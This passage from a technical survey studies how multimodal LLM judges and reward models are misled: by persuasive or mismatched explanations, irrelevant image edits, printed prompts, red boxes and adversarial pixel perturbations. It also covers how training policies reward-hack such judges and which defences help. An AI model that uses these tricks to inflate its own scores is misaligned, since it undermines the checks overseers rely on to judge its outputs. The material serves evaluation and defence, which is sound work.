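For GPT-4o as a judge, the corrected ratio is 94% on the 2024 benchmark and 71% on VL-RewardBench. The uncorrected ratios are much closer, at 99% and 95%. On the 2024 benchmark, the text of the answers was almost enough to predict which one people preferred, so a judge can score well while making little use of the image. The small gain from the image is therefore partly due to a flaw in the benchmark.

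Zou and colleagues then looked for the text feature the judges were following. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o labelled the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the less informative one.

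GPT-4o's two accuracies as a judge were 85.3% and 26.3%, a bias of 59 points. The lower figure is far worse than guessing. This is easy to miss in the benchmark's average because people preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs. When Zou and colleagues used equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Length accounts for only part of the effect. When the two answers were similar in length, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 33.7.

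This definition includes every pair in which people chose the less informative answer, whatever their reason. Some may have chosen it for its clarity, so the 59 points don't measure disregard for the image alone. Zou and colleagues also show examples in which a judge answers the question correctly when asked directly, then prefers a wrong answer that contradicts its own. Measuring how often this happens requires a study that controls the visual error.

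### Errors the judge can see but does not use

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues started from correct answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They call a judge's failure to prefer the original answer perceptual judgment bias. It is narrower than informativeness bias because the altered answer always contradicts the image.

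They also asked each judge the underlying question directly. If a judge that failed on a pair also got this question wrong, they attributed the error to poor perception. If it got the question right, they attributed the error to unused perception, meaning that the judge had failed to apply what it could see. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 30.5% of the pairs, with 14.0 points due to poor perception and 16.4 to unused perception. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained to judge, failed on 23.5%, with 9.4 points due to poor perception and 14.1 to unused perception. Both models could therefore answer the direct question in more than half of the cases they got wrong. The split is approximate, since a model may find a detail when a question points to it but miss it when reading two long answers.

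Both judges were over 80% accurate when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, but their accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge that catches badly reasoned answers may therefore miss well-reasoned ones with a visual error.

Some scoring models, by contrast, have lost part of their ability to read images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports tests with pairs of captions that differ by an added, replaced or swapped detail. HPSv3, which was trained on human preferences between pictures, did worse on these tests than the VLM it was built from, with that VLM's probability of "yes" used as its score. Training a judge to predict which picture people like can apparently weaken the skills it needs to check a picture against a prompt.

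### JUPE: the same answer with and without an explanation

Policies often write out their reasoning before the answer, so a judge usually receives both. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of that reasoning. Its benchmark, JUPE, which appeared in October 2026, keeps the image, question and answer fixed and varies only the explanation, so any systematic change in the verdict must come from the explanation. This design is stricter than comparing two different answers, which may differ in many ways at once.

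The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 screen candidate questions with extended reasoning, and removed those it answered wrongly or flagged as faulty. The weaker GPT-5.4 mini then answered the remaining 180, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The wrong answers are therefore real mistakes by a model, and they are hard to catch. The 14 judges averaged only 52% when they answered the questions themselves.

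A judge sees the image, the question and the proposed answer, but no gold response. It labels the answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues count either "incorrect" label as a rejection. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations, mostly in 80 to 100 words. The chain-of-thought explanation is the reasoning the model produced together with the answer, and the plain explanation is a justification it wrote afterwards. The persuasive explanations use 41 techniques, including flattery, appeals to authority and threats.

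The table gives the mean rejection rates of the 14 judges. The last two columns are calculated from these means with formulas explained below.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | Correct answers rejected (IRR) | Discriminability d' | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
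| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Vacuous (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

With a chain of thought, the false acceptance rate rises from 57.6% to 71.4%, while the false rejection rate halves. Overall accuracy drops only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% for the three kinds of plausible explanation. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rises even though it accepts more wrong answers.

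#### Did the judges get worse, or just more lenient?

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two possibilities. It treats each verdict as a comparison between the judge's impression of an answer and a bar that the answer has to clear. Discriminability, d', measures how far apart the impressions of correct and wrong answers lie. The criterion, c, gives the position of the bar, and a lower c means a more lenient judge. CRR is the rejection rate for wrong answers and IRR the rejection rate for correct ones:

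d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 16% becomes about −1. Without an explanation, z(0.424) is −0.192 and z(0.233) is −0.729, which gives:

d' = −0.192 + 0.729 = 0.537

c = ½ (−0.192 − 0.729) = −0.46

With a chain of thought, z(0.286) is −0.565 and z(0.117) is −1.190:

d' = −0.565 + 1.190 = 0.625

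c = ½ (−0.565 − 1.190) = −0.88

The bar moved by 0.42 and discriminability (d') by only 0.09. If the bar had moved this far and d' had not changed, the judges would have rejected 27% of the wrong answers and 13% of the correct ones. The observed rates, 28.6% and 11.7%, are very close to these.

Cai and colleagues also compute both values for each judge before averaging, and get a similar result. The chain of thought lowered c by 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.56). It raised d' by 0.09, but the interval of −0.10 to +0.31 allows for a modest improvement or a slight decline. The judges were also weak before the chain of thought was added. A judge with a d' of 0.54 and an ideally placed bar would be right about 61% of the time on an even mix of correct and wrong answers.

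#### What the controls rule out

The effect could simply come from a longer prompt. The vacuous control tests this by adding a generic paragraph about "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" that never mentions the question or the answer. This made the judges slightly stricter. The control also provides a baseline for how often verdicts change without relevant new information. With the vacuous text, judges accepted 10% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with 36% to 39% with a plausible explanation.

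In the mismatched control, the answer comes with reasoning about a different question from the same domain. Judges rejected 54.0% of correct answers, up from 23.3%, although the prompt asked only whether the answer was correct. Judges evidently grade how well the explanation fits the answer, and a good fit makes them more likely to accept the answer even when the image contradicts both.

Across the 41 techniques, the amount of persuasive language did not correlate with the drop in rejections. Threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points and dense information lowered it by 14.4, so a policy would not need manipulative prose to benefit.

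For 11 of the judges, Cai and colleagues also replaced the image with a blank one. Without explanations, these judges rejected 42.6% of wrong answers and 25.9% of correct ones when shown the original image, a gap of 16.7 points. With the blank image, they rejected 59.9% and 54.3%, a gap of 5.6 points. Discriminability fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation type, so the judges do use the image.

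Explanations also had a larger effect when the image was blank. Adding a chain of thought to wrong answers lowered the judges' rejection rate by 17.6 points with the real image and by 25.5 points with the blank one. With the blank image and a chain of thought, the judges accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

#### The two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when those answers came with plausible explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, depending on the type of explanation. Its criterion moved slightly towards rejection, by about the same amount for plausible and vacuous text, so the content of the explanation made little difference. It was also the judge least affected by mismatched reasoning.

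GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Its criterion hardly moved, but d' increased by 0.22 to 0.50 with plausible explanations and by 0.29 with the vacuous text. Because the vacuous text also helped, the arguments in the explanations probably contributed little to the improvement.

These exceptions are based on few answers. Of the 96 wrong answers in the set, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected at most six more than before, and Luna about eleven more. On a second set of 120 questions about everyday photos, plain explanations lowered the share of wrong answers Luna rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept rejecting more than 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore more likely than Luna to be truly resistant. A related model, Gemini 3 Pro, was also the best judge on black images in MM-JudgeBias.

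#### How far the result extends

The eight open models rejected wrong answers less often, by about 20 percentage points on average. Four of the six proprietary models dropped by between 4 and 13 points. On the everyday photos, plain explanations lowered the mean rejection rate for 12 judges from 73.0% to 57.5%, and a red box around the object named in the answer lowered it further. On the main set, explanations written by Gemini 3 Flash had nearly the same effect as those written by GPT-5.4 mini.

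Cai and colleagues also built a set of 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. Errors on easy questions are harder to hide, but judges still accept some wrong answers to questions they can answer themselves.

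Explanations had a larger effect on six open judges when Cai and colleagues merged the explanation and the answer into a single response, as a policy would normally write them. On a scale from 0 to 100, explanations raised the mean rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points in the merged format, compared with about 14 when the two were separate.

The main experiment is limited because it ran the proprietary judges with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning might help them. Reasoning before the verdict did not help the six open judges, which still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points.

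A model can also do well in MM-JudgeBias but poorly in JUPE. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had the best overall average of the open models in MM-JudgeBias, but in JUPE the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 40.6% to 12.5% with a chain of thought. Noticing that an image is missing or unrelated is easier than finding the one detail that contradicts a fluent argument.

### Why text wins

Most of the evidence on causes comes from models that answer questions about images, so applying it to judges is an inference. Still, the evidence rules out some simple explanations.

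One explanation for why a VLM follows text over a conflicting image is that it gives text more weight. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested this with a two-parameter model that combines the evidence from each source with prior beliefs. The model accurately predicted which source a VLM would follow, including under new combinations of degraded text and images. It also separates the weight a VLM gives a source from the strength of that source's evidence, so a VLM can follow the text even while giving the image more weight. In an invented example, the text supports one answer with a strength of 4 and the image supports another with a strength of 2. If the VLM gives the image one and a half times as much weight as the text, the text still wins by 4 to 3.

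*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. When a prompt states a wrong number of objects, models stop correcting it as the true count rises and the visual evidence becomes harder to read. The blank-image results in JUPE follow the same pattern, since explanations had more effect when nothing in the image could contradict them. Degrading the image mattered less than blanking it. Under strong compression or noise, the effect of explanations on nine JUPE judges was 18 to 19 points, compared with 16 on clean images.

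Reliance on text also varies by task, which a fixed preference for text doesn't explain. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) gave six open models an image and a text that conflicted, with one of the two degraded so that it was hard to read. On arithmetic problems, five of the six moved away from degraded text more strongly than from degraded images. On charts, all six moved away from degraded images more strongly, as did GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Testing a judge on documents may therefore not predict how it treats charts.

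A model's prior expectations can also override the image, even without misleading text. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) intervened in 11 open models when the image conflicted with the models' expectations. Which one determined the answer depended on how clear the image was and how strong the expectation was. The study also identified attention heads, components that move information between parts of the input, through which the image influences the answer. Removing these heads made the models answer from expectation. Amplifying them restored the image-based answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where expectation had determined it. These results are causal evidence for this route from image to answer, but they suggest that amplifying the heads is only a partial fix.

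A model that pays more attention to an image doesn't necessarily base its answer on it. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) measured the share of attention that goes to visual tokens when an accompanying document is misleading. The share rose in InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, and rose slightly in LLaVA-1.6. Among cases where the document conflicted with the image, a low share was associated with following the text, but the study draws no causal conclusion from this.

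Explanations of how models acquired these habits are more speculative. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that the habits arise because language alone often predicts the right answer better than pixels do, and because benchmarks reward models for exploiting this. That is plausible, and benchmarks for judges have the same flaw, since judges in Zou and colleagues' tests lost little accuracy without the image. But none of these studies retrained a judge with and without such shortcuts to see whether the bias disappears.

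Zou and colleagues hypothesize that detail distracts the judge from the image, because they found that the image improves accuracy most on pairs where the less informative answer is better. However, a change in accuracy cannot show where the judge's attention went. Instructions may also contribute, since common judging prompts list depth and level of detail among the criteria, and a judge that rewards detail is partly following them. A developer can check this by removing those criteria and running the same pairs again.

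### What the remedies gain

For each remedy, the table compares the same judge or judges with and without it. The sizes of the gains are not comparable across rows that use different measures.

| Remedy | Judge | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRCH | GPT-4o | Agreement with human choices | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| BIRCH | LLaVA-1.6-34B | Agreement with human choices | 59.0% | 61.5% |
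| Own answer as a reference | GPT-4o | Agreement with human choices | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Training on perturbed examples | Flex-Judge-VL-7B | Errors on planted visual mistakes | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| "Be conservative" prompt | Mean of 10 judges | Wrong answers rejected despite persuasion | 24.4% | 30.4% |
| "Answer first" prompt | Mean of 10 judges | Wrong answers rejected despite persuasion | 24.4% | 27.5% |
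| Inspecting each input in turn | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MM-JudgeBias overall score | 0.660 | 0.726 |

BIRCH is Zou and colleagues' remedy for informativeness bias. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, removing claims that the image doesn't support. It then merges the corrected versions into one reference text and compares the original answers with it. In the airliner example, the reference would mention a commercial airliner and state that the aircraft's model can't be confirmed. The claim about a Boeing 747 would then conflict with the reference text, and judges handle conflicts between texts much better than conflicts between a text and an image.

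The gains across eight judges and two benchmarks range from about 2.6 to 9.8 points. Strong models benefit most because they correct more of the errors. The extra step roughly doubles the time per judgment, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in one test. The bias remains large. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o improved from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance.

A simpler version has the judge answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. GPT-4o then did better on pairs with a misleadingly informative answer, but worse on the rest and slightly worse overall. It penalised correct details in the candidates that its own answer had left out. BIRCH avoids this by building the reference from the candidates, but it applies to pairwise choices, and its reported results do not cover explanations like those in JUPE.

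Park, Choi and colleagues trained the judge itself with GRPO on about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, a version with a visual error, and a version with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The judge earned the full reward for ranking the three in that order, and a smaller reward the further its ranking was from that order. Errors due to poor perception fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors due to the judge not using what it perceived fell from 14.1% to 7.6%.

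That is a substantial gain on mistakes of the kind used in training. The benefit for judging in general is smaller, and ordinary preference pairs provide most of it. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training samples per version, training on ordinary preference pairs raised the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.404 to 0.454. Perturbed examples raised it to 0.458 with the same type of reward and to 0.476 with the ranking reward. A developer who already has good preference data can expect only a modest further improvement in overall agreement.

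Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply but the least reliable. Cai and colleagues tested this on 10 judges by adding a single sentence to the prompt. Persuasive explanations had lowered the judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers by nearly 16 points. Telling the judge to be conservative in accepting answers recovered 6 of those points, but two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of that gain, and the other eight judges improved by about 2 points on average. Having the judge determine its own answer first recovered 3 points, and warnings that the explanation might be biased or persuasive recovered about 1.

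These prompts mainly make the judge stricter again. The two strongest barely change how well it tells good outputs from bad ones (d', calculated from the mean rates, stays between 0.51 and 0.55 with or without them). A developer whose judge outputs a probability or a fine-grained score can get the same effect by raising the acceptance threshold, using labelled outputs that include explanations to set it.

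Lee, Park and Im got better results with a longer prompt that tells the judge to break down the criteria, inspect each input and combine the findings. This prompt noticeably improved Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.612 to 0.645, but LLaVA-Critic-7B's score rose only from 0.647 to 0.653. A shorter instruction to verify every input made LLaVA-Critic-7B worse.

When only the final answer matters, the developer can also remove the explanation before the judge sees it. In JUPE's no-explanation condition, judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers, compared with 28.6% when they saw an explanation, but they also rejected more correct answers (23.3% compared with 11.7%). Removing the explanation doesn't work when the judge should assess the reasoning too, as with a long description of a scene.

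### Running the tests on a new judge

A developer can run most of these tests on the labelled outputs from the earlier comparison with human verdicts, but first needs to check that judging those outputs requires the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) checks its own questions by withholding the image and confirming that the accuracy of open models falls to what text alone allows. Withholding the image from a judge likewise shows whether it can tell good outputs from bad ones by their wording. Outputs that it can classify correctly without the image are of little use for the tests that follow.

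Next, the developer has the judge rate every output with its own image, a black image and an image from another sample. Ratings should drop with the black image and the image from another sample. The developer then has the judge rate the outputs with and without the policy's explanations, and calculates d' and c from the two rejection rates. If c falls, the judge needs a higher threshold or a stricter prompt. A fall in d' is more serious, because no threshold can restore information that the judge no longer uses. With 100 wrong answers, a rejection rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between judges are not reliable.

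A finer test edits the image so that a correct answer becomes wrong, for example by changing a red mug to a blue one. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may be ignoring the image, or it may have failed to perceive the edit. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out the second possibility and warns that success on the original image does not rule it out, since the judge has to read the edited one. The developer can distinguish these cases by asking the judge about the changed detail in the edited image. If it still answers "red", it needs a sharper image or a better vision encoder. If it answers "blue" but accepts "red mug" anyway, it can see the change, and BIRCH or training on planted errors is worth trying.

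## Checking how altered inputs change the score

A judge that uses the image can still respond to features unrelated to quality, such as a black border or a word printed in the corner. A developer can test for this by altering an output in a way that doesn't improve it and having the judge score it again. If the score rises, a policy could get the same increase without producing better outputs.

### Designing the test

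The developer might brighten the picture of the red mug with the unwanted spoon, add a border or print "red mug" along the top edge. None of these edits removes the spoon, so the score should stay the same or fall. The developer can test text the same way, for instance by adding a reassuring phrase to an answer for a blind user.

An alteration may also do real damage, as when printed text covers an important object or extra brightness spoils a night scene. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, checked for this before they attributed a changed score to bias. Their benchmark, EditJudgeBias, has 1,196 images that models had edited according to an instruction. The researchers added cues to these images, such as borders, boxes and stickers. For each of ten image cues, annotators checked 30 examples to see whether the cue had changed the requested edit. For one cue,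 a magnified inset of the edited area, they saw at least a slight change in 11 of the 30 examples and in none of the 30 controls, so the study reports that cue separately.

VLMs also checked the images, and Huang and colleagues tested these VLMs on deliberately damaged images. GPT-4o mini usually detected a blurred edit but rarely detected that an edit had been undone. A developer who uses a VLM to confirm that alterations are harmless should therefore test it in the same way.

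Scores also vary when the image stays the same. Huang and colleagues had each judge rate 200 unaltered images a second time. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5.5's two ratings for following the instruction differed by about 0.9 points on average, and Kimi K2.5's by about 0.2. A sham edit, which only re-saves the image as a high-quality JPEG, provides a second baseline. The average signed change measures bias better than the average absolute change, because random increases and decreases mostly cancel over many images.

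The developer should choose the strength of each edit in advance, or choose it on half of the images and measure the effect on the other half. Trying many strengths and reporting only the largest effect makes any judge look more biased than it is.

### What FRAME found

Hwang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on judges of generated images. Their benchmark, FRAME (2025), has 500 images, with 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. To get pictures of varying accuracy, they changed some details of a prompt before generating the picture. For example, a prompt for three flamingos in a meadow could become one for four flamingos in a rainforest. The judges then compared the picture with the original prompt. People also rated how well each picture matched, from 1 to 5, and the mean was 2.57.

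Eight judges scored the pictures from 0 to 5 before and after a series of edits. Some edits changed the brightness or the mid-tones, added a black border or drew boxes around objects. Others printed text on the picture, either the words "Reference Image", a keyword from the prompt or the whole prompt. The table gives some of the mean scores.

| Judge | Pictures | Edit | Before | After | Change in points | Change in percent |
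|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Animals | Boxes | 1.17 | 1.38 | +0.21 | +18% |
| GPT-4.1 | Indoor | Whole prompt | 1.78 | 1.89 | +0.11 | +6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Indoor | Border | 1.38 | 1.61 | +0.23 | +17% |
| GPT-4o | Animals | Boxes | 0.67 | 1.19 | +0.52 | +78% |
| GPT-4o | Indoor | Boxes | 1.14 | 2.05 | +0.91 | +80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | People | Brightness | 2.14 | 2.25 | +0.11 | +5% |
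| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Animals | Boxes | 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.15 | −7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Animals | Whole prompt | 0.83 | 1.74 | +0.91 | +110% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Animals | Whole prompt | 3.17 | 4.56 | +1.39 | +44% |

Some of the percentages are misleading because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o's 78% rise on animals is only about half a point. LLaVA-OneVision-7B has the largest rise in points in the results, 1.39, but its percentage rise is less than half of LLaVA-1.5-13B's.

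Printing the whole prompt on the image raised the mean score for every judge in every domain. Other edits had mixed effects. Adding the words "Reference Image" lowered GPT-4o's mean score in all five domains, and applying a beauty filter to pictures of people raised the scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four.

Many of the smaller rises are weak evidence because Hwang and colleagues tried 16 levels of brightness, five text positions and seven border widths, then reported the most effective setting of each kind for each judge and domain. The best of 16 brightness levels will often score higher than the original even if brightness has no real effect. The box results avoid this problem because one of the researchers drew a single set of boxes by hand. The largest whole-prompt effects are also probably too big to be explained by choosing the best of five positions.

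The boxes raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor pictures, bringing it closer to the human average of 2.48, perhaps by helping it find objects it had missed. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average for animals moved further from the human average of 2.52. Hwang and colleagues did not measure whether the edits changed the judges' agreement with people on individual pictures. FRAME therefore shows that irrelevant edits change scores, but not how much this harms the ranking of pictures.

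Even a small shift in score can matter in training if only some outputs have the feature, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. If three of four equally good pictures score 3.0 and the fourth scores 3.1 because it contains printed text, the fourth receives an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

#### Pairwise choices

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the bias can reverse a comparison. For each prompt, they generated a second picture with the same settings and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the two in both orders. In four of the five domains, the original pictures won no more often than the new ones. With the prompt printed on them, the originals won more often in all four. The pictures came from the same generator and were probably close in quality, as in a GRPO group, so a modest bias could reverse the result.

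#### Warnings in the prompt

Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes hardly helped. The table gives GPT-4.1 mini's mean scores across the four domains where every edit was possible.

| Judge's prompt | Original | With border | With whole prompt | With boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Warning about superficial changes | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| Reasoning before the score | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.79 |

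The border added 0.14 points with the standard prompt and 0.13 with either the reasoning prompt or the warning prompt. Reasoning reduced the percentage increase from 10.4% to 7.4%, almost entirely because the score without the border was higher. Reasoning also made the judge respond to boxes, which had slightly lowered its score under the standard prompt. The warning mainly made the judge a little stricter with every picture.

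### Results from newer judges

FRAME tested judges that are now old. The newest GPT models among them date from April 2025, so its effect sizes are a poor guide to current judges.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and an older judge built on GPT-4o. Edits like those in FRAME mostly lowered the scores these judges gave. A keyword printed on the image lowered the mean rating for editing quality by 0.55 to 1.07 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a red box lowered it by 0.25 to 1.17. A black border lowered the mean rating by 0.31 to 0.45 points for four of the judges and left it almost unchanged for Kimi K2.5.

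The two benchmarks test different things, so their results don't show that newer judges have overcome the weakness. A judge in EditJudgeBias also rates whether the editing model preserved the rest of the image, so some of the points lost for an unrequested box or printed word may be fair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cover the requested edit but not every aspect of visual quality. They also printed a single keyword, whereas the most consistent effect in FRAME came from printing the whole prompt.

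Cues that lower scores can still damage a reward. Leaving out the doubtful inset, cues significantly changed a judge's agreement with human ratings in 34 cases and reduced it in 33 of them. A policy trained on a judge that penalizes harmless features could learn to avoid them, and good outputs with those features would be scored too low.

The cue that raised scores most reliably was a note in the judge's prompt saying that previous reviewers had rated the edit highly. With the image unchanged, the note raised all five judges' ratings for editing quality by 0.41 to 0.62 points. Developers can avoid this by keeping earlier scores and other people's opinions out of the prompt.

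#### JUPE's red box

A visual cue can also make a wrong answer look better supported. Cai and colleagues tested this with the 120 questions about everyday photos in JUPE, their benchmark of how explanations affect verdicts. Each question had one correct and one wrong answer, and a red box marked the object named in the answer. Suppose the question is what a man is holding, and the photo shows an umbrella in his hand and a bag at his feet. For the wrong answer, "a bag", the box would surround the bag, correctly showing that there is one, but this has no bearing on what the man is holding.

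On average, the 12 judges rejected 57.5% of wrong answers when the answers came with a plain explanation and 50.3% when they also came with the box. Their rejection rate for correct answers barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.6%, so the box made them less accurate overall.

Individual judges differed widely from the average. With the box, the eight open judges' rejection rate for wrong answers was about 10 percentage points lower, and Gemma 3-27B's rate fell from 59.2% to 41.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers with the box than without it. The judge's prompt also described the marked region as visual evidence for the answer, and no version of the test included the box without that description, so part of the drop may come from the wording.

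### Why a barely visible change can be enough

An adversarial perturbation can be much harder to notice than a border or a red box, because it can spread a tiny change over the whole picture.

Suppose a judge receives a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 338,688 inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For every input i, the gradient gᵢ describes how quickly the score s changes as that input increases. If each input of a picture x changes by a small amount δᵢ, the new score is approximately:

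s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the score as a straight line near the original picture. Now set a limit ε on how far any input may move. The sum is largest when every input moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the score, so the negative terms disappear:

largest rise ≈ ε × Σ |gᵢ|

A common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If the average size of the gradients is 0.0001, the result is:

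8/255 × 338,688 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.06

Each input contributes only about three millionths of a point, but together they add more than one point on a scale of 1 to 5. The gradient here is invented, and real gradients vary between judges, pictures and scoring protocols.

Random noise is a poor test of this weakness. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. With gradients of equal size, the score typically changes by about 0.002 points, some 580 times less than with the coordinated change. A judge can therefore give steady scores to noisy or compressed pictures and still be vulnerable to a perturbation chosen to change its score.

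The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the changes to the input grow, because the gradients change too. If the score is a probability, it cannot rise above 1. If the judge gives whole-number grades, a small rise in the underlying score has no effect until it reaches the next grade. Resizing or compressing the image before judging may also disrupt a finely tuned perturbation, although a perturbation can be designed to survive these steps.

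### Who or what finds the weakness

To calculate the gradients exactly, someone needs the judge's weights, the numbers that define the model. How serious a weakness is therefore depends on what others can see and what they can change.

| Who or what | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tester | Weights, prompt and scores | Any part of the input |
| An outsider, when the judge is an open model | Weights, but perhaps not the prompt | The output submitted for judging |
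| An outsider, when the judge is a closed model | Scores or verdicts, and sometimes neither | The output submitted for judging |
| A policy in training | No direct view, only the effect of rewards on its updates | Its own outputs |

An outsider might be a company that wants a higher place in a public ranking, or a user trying to get a forbidden image past a safety check. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that small image changes substantially raised the scores that open judges gave but barely moved GPT-5's. Keeping a judge's weights private removes the easiest way to tailor a perturbation to it, but doesn't protect against visible cues, which raised the scores that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave in FRAME.

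A policy in training finds the judge's weaknesses by trial and error, without planning to deceive it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this situation, in which rewards rise while the policy's reasoning becomes less faithful to the image. A policy can only discover features that appear in its own outputs. An image generator could easily drift towards brighter pictures or printed words, but if it learns only from scores, it is unlikely to find a precise pattern across 338,688 inputs.

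In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to find bad responses that text reward models score highly. They trained one model specifically to find such responses, and they trained an ordinary policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results. A response counted as a success if the reward model preferred it to one that people considered better.

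| Reward model | Deliberate search | Over-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

Each rate comes from about 50 responses, but the differences are large. In a related experiment with a simulated standard of quality, the over-trained policy's responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The deliberate search found much cruder failures. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text.

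A deliberate search for weaknesses overestimates what an ordinary training run will exploit. A training run without obvious problems is no evidence that the judge can withstand someone who wants to fool it, and treating it as evidence is more dangerous than relying on an overly pessimistic search. A judge that only provides rewards inside a company mainly needs tests on features that the policy can produce, while a judge that ranks or approves outsiders' submissions also needs a deliberate search.

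### Defences

The best-measured defence here is adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that fool the reward model and train it to reject them. Bukharin and colleagues tested it on text only. They searched for responses that the reward model scored highly but a second reward model scored poorly. They paired each one with an ordinary response, which they labelled as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

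The new reward model mainly made training more stable. Policies trained with it stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional reward model. In the simulated setting, their peak quality was only slightly higher. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for text reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer comparing benchmark scores would have missed most of the gain.

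Two rounds of this defence took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The method also depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses bad responses that both models score highly.

Subtracting points during training whenever two reward models disagree takes less compute, but Bukharin and colleagues explain that it works less well because disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05). Disagreement was a useful warning only for the extreme responses from the deliberate search, where the correlation was −0.70. Another alternative adds training pairs in which the worse response belongs to a different prompt. This was competitive, though training was less stable than with adversarial examples, and developers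 can combine the two. A VLM version could use answers about a different image, which many judges fail to penalise enough.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward model adversarially while the image generator is learning. Benchmark scores were similar to those from training with a fixed reward, but the new method won 70% of picture comparisons on image quality when the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences, and 85.3% on aesthetics when the reward was legible text. Training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality, so some bias remained. Neither reward was a VLM judge, so the benefit for VLM judges is uncertain.

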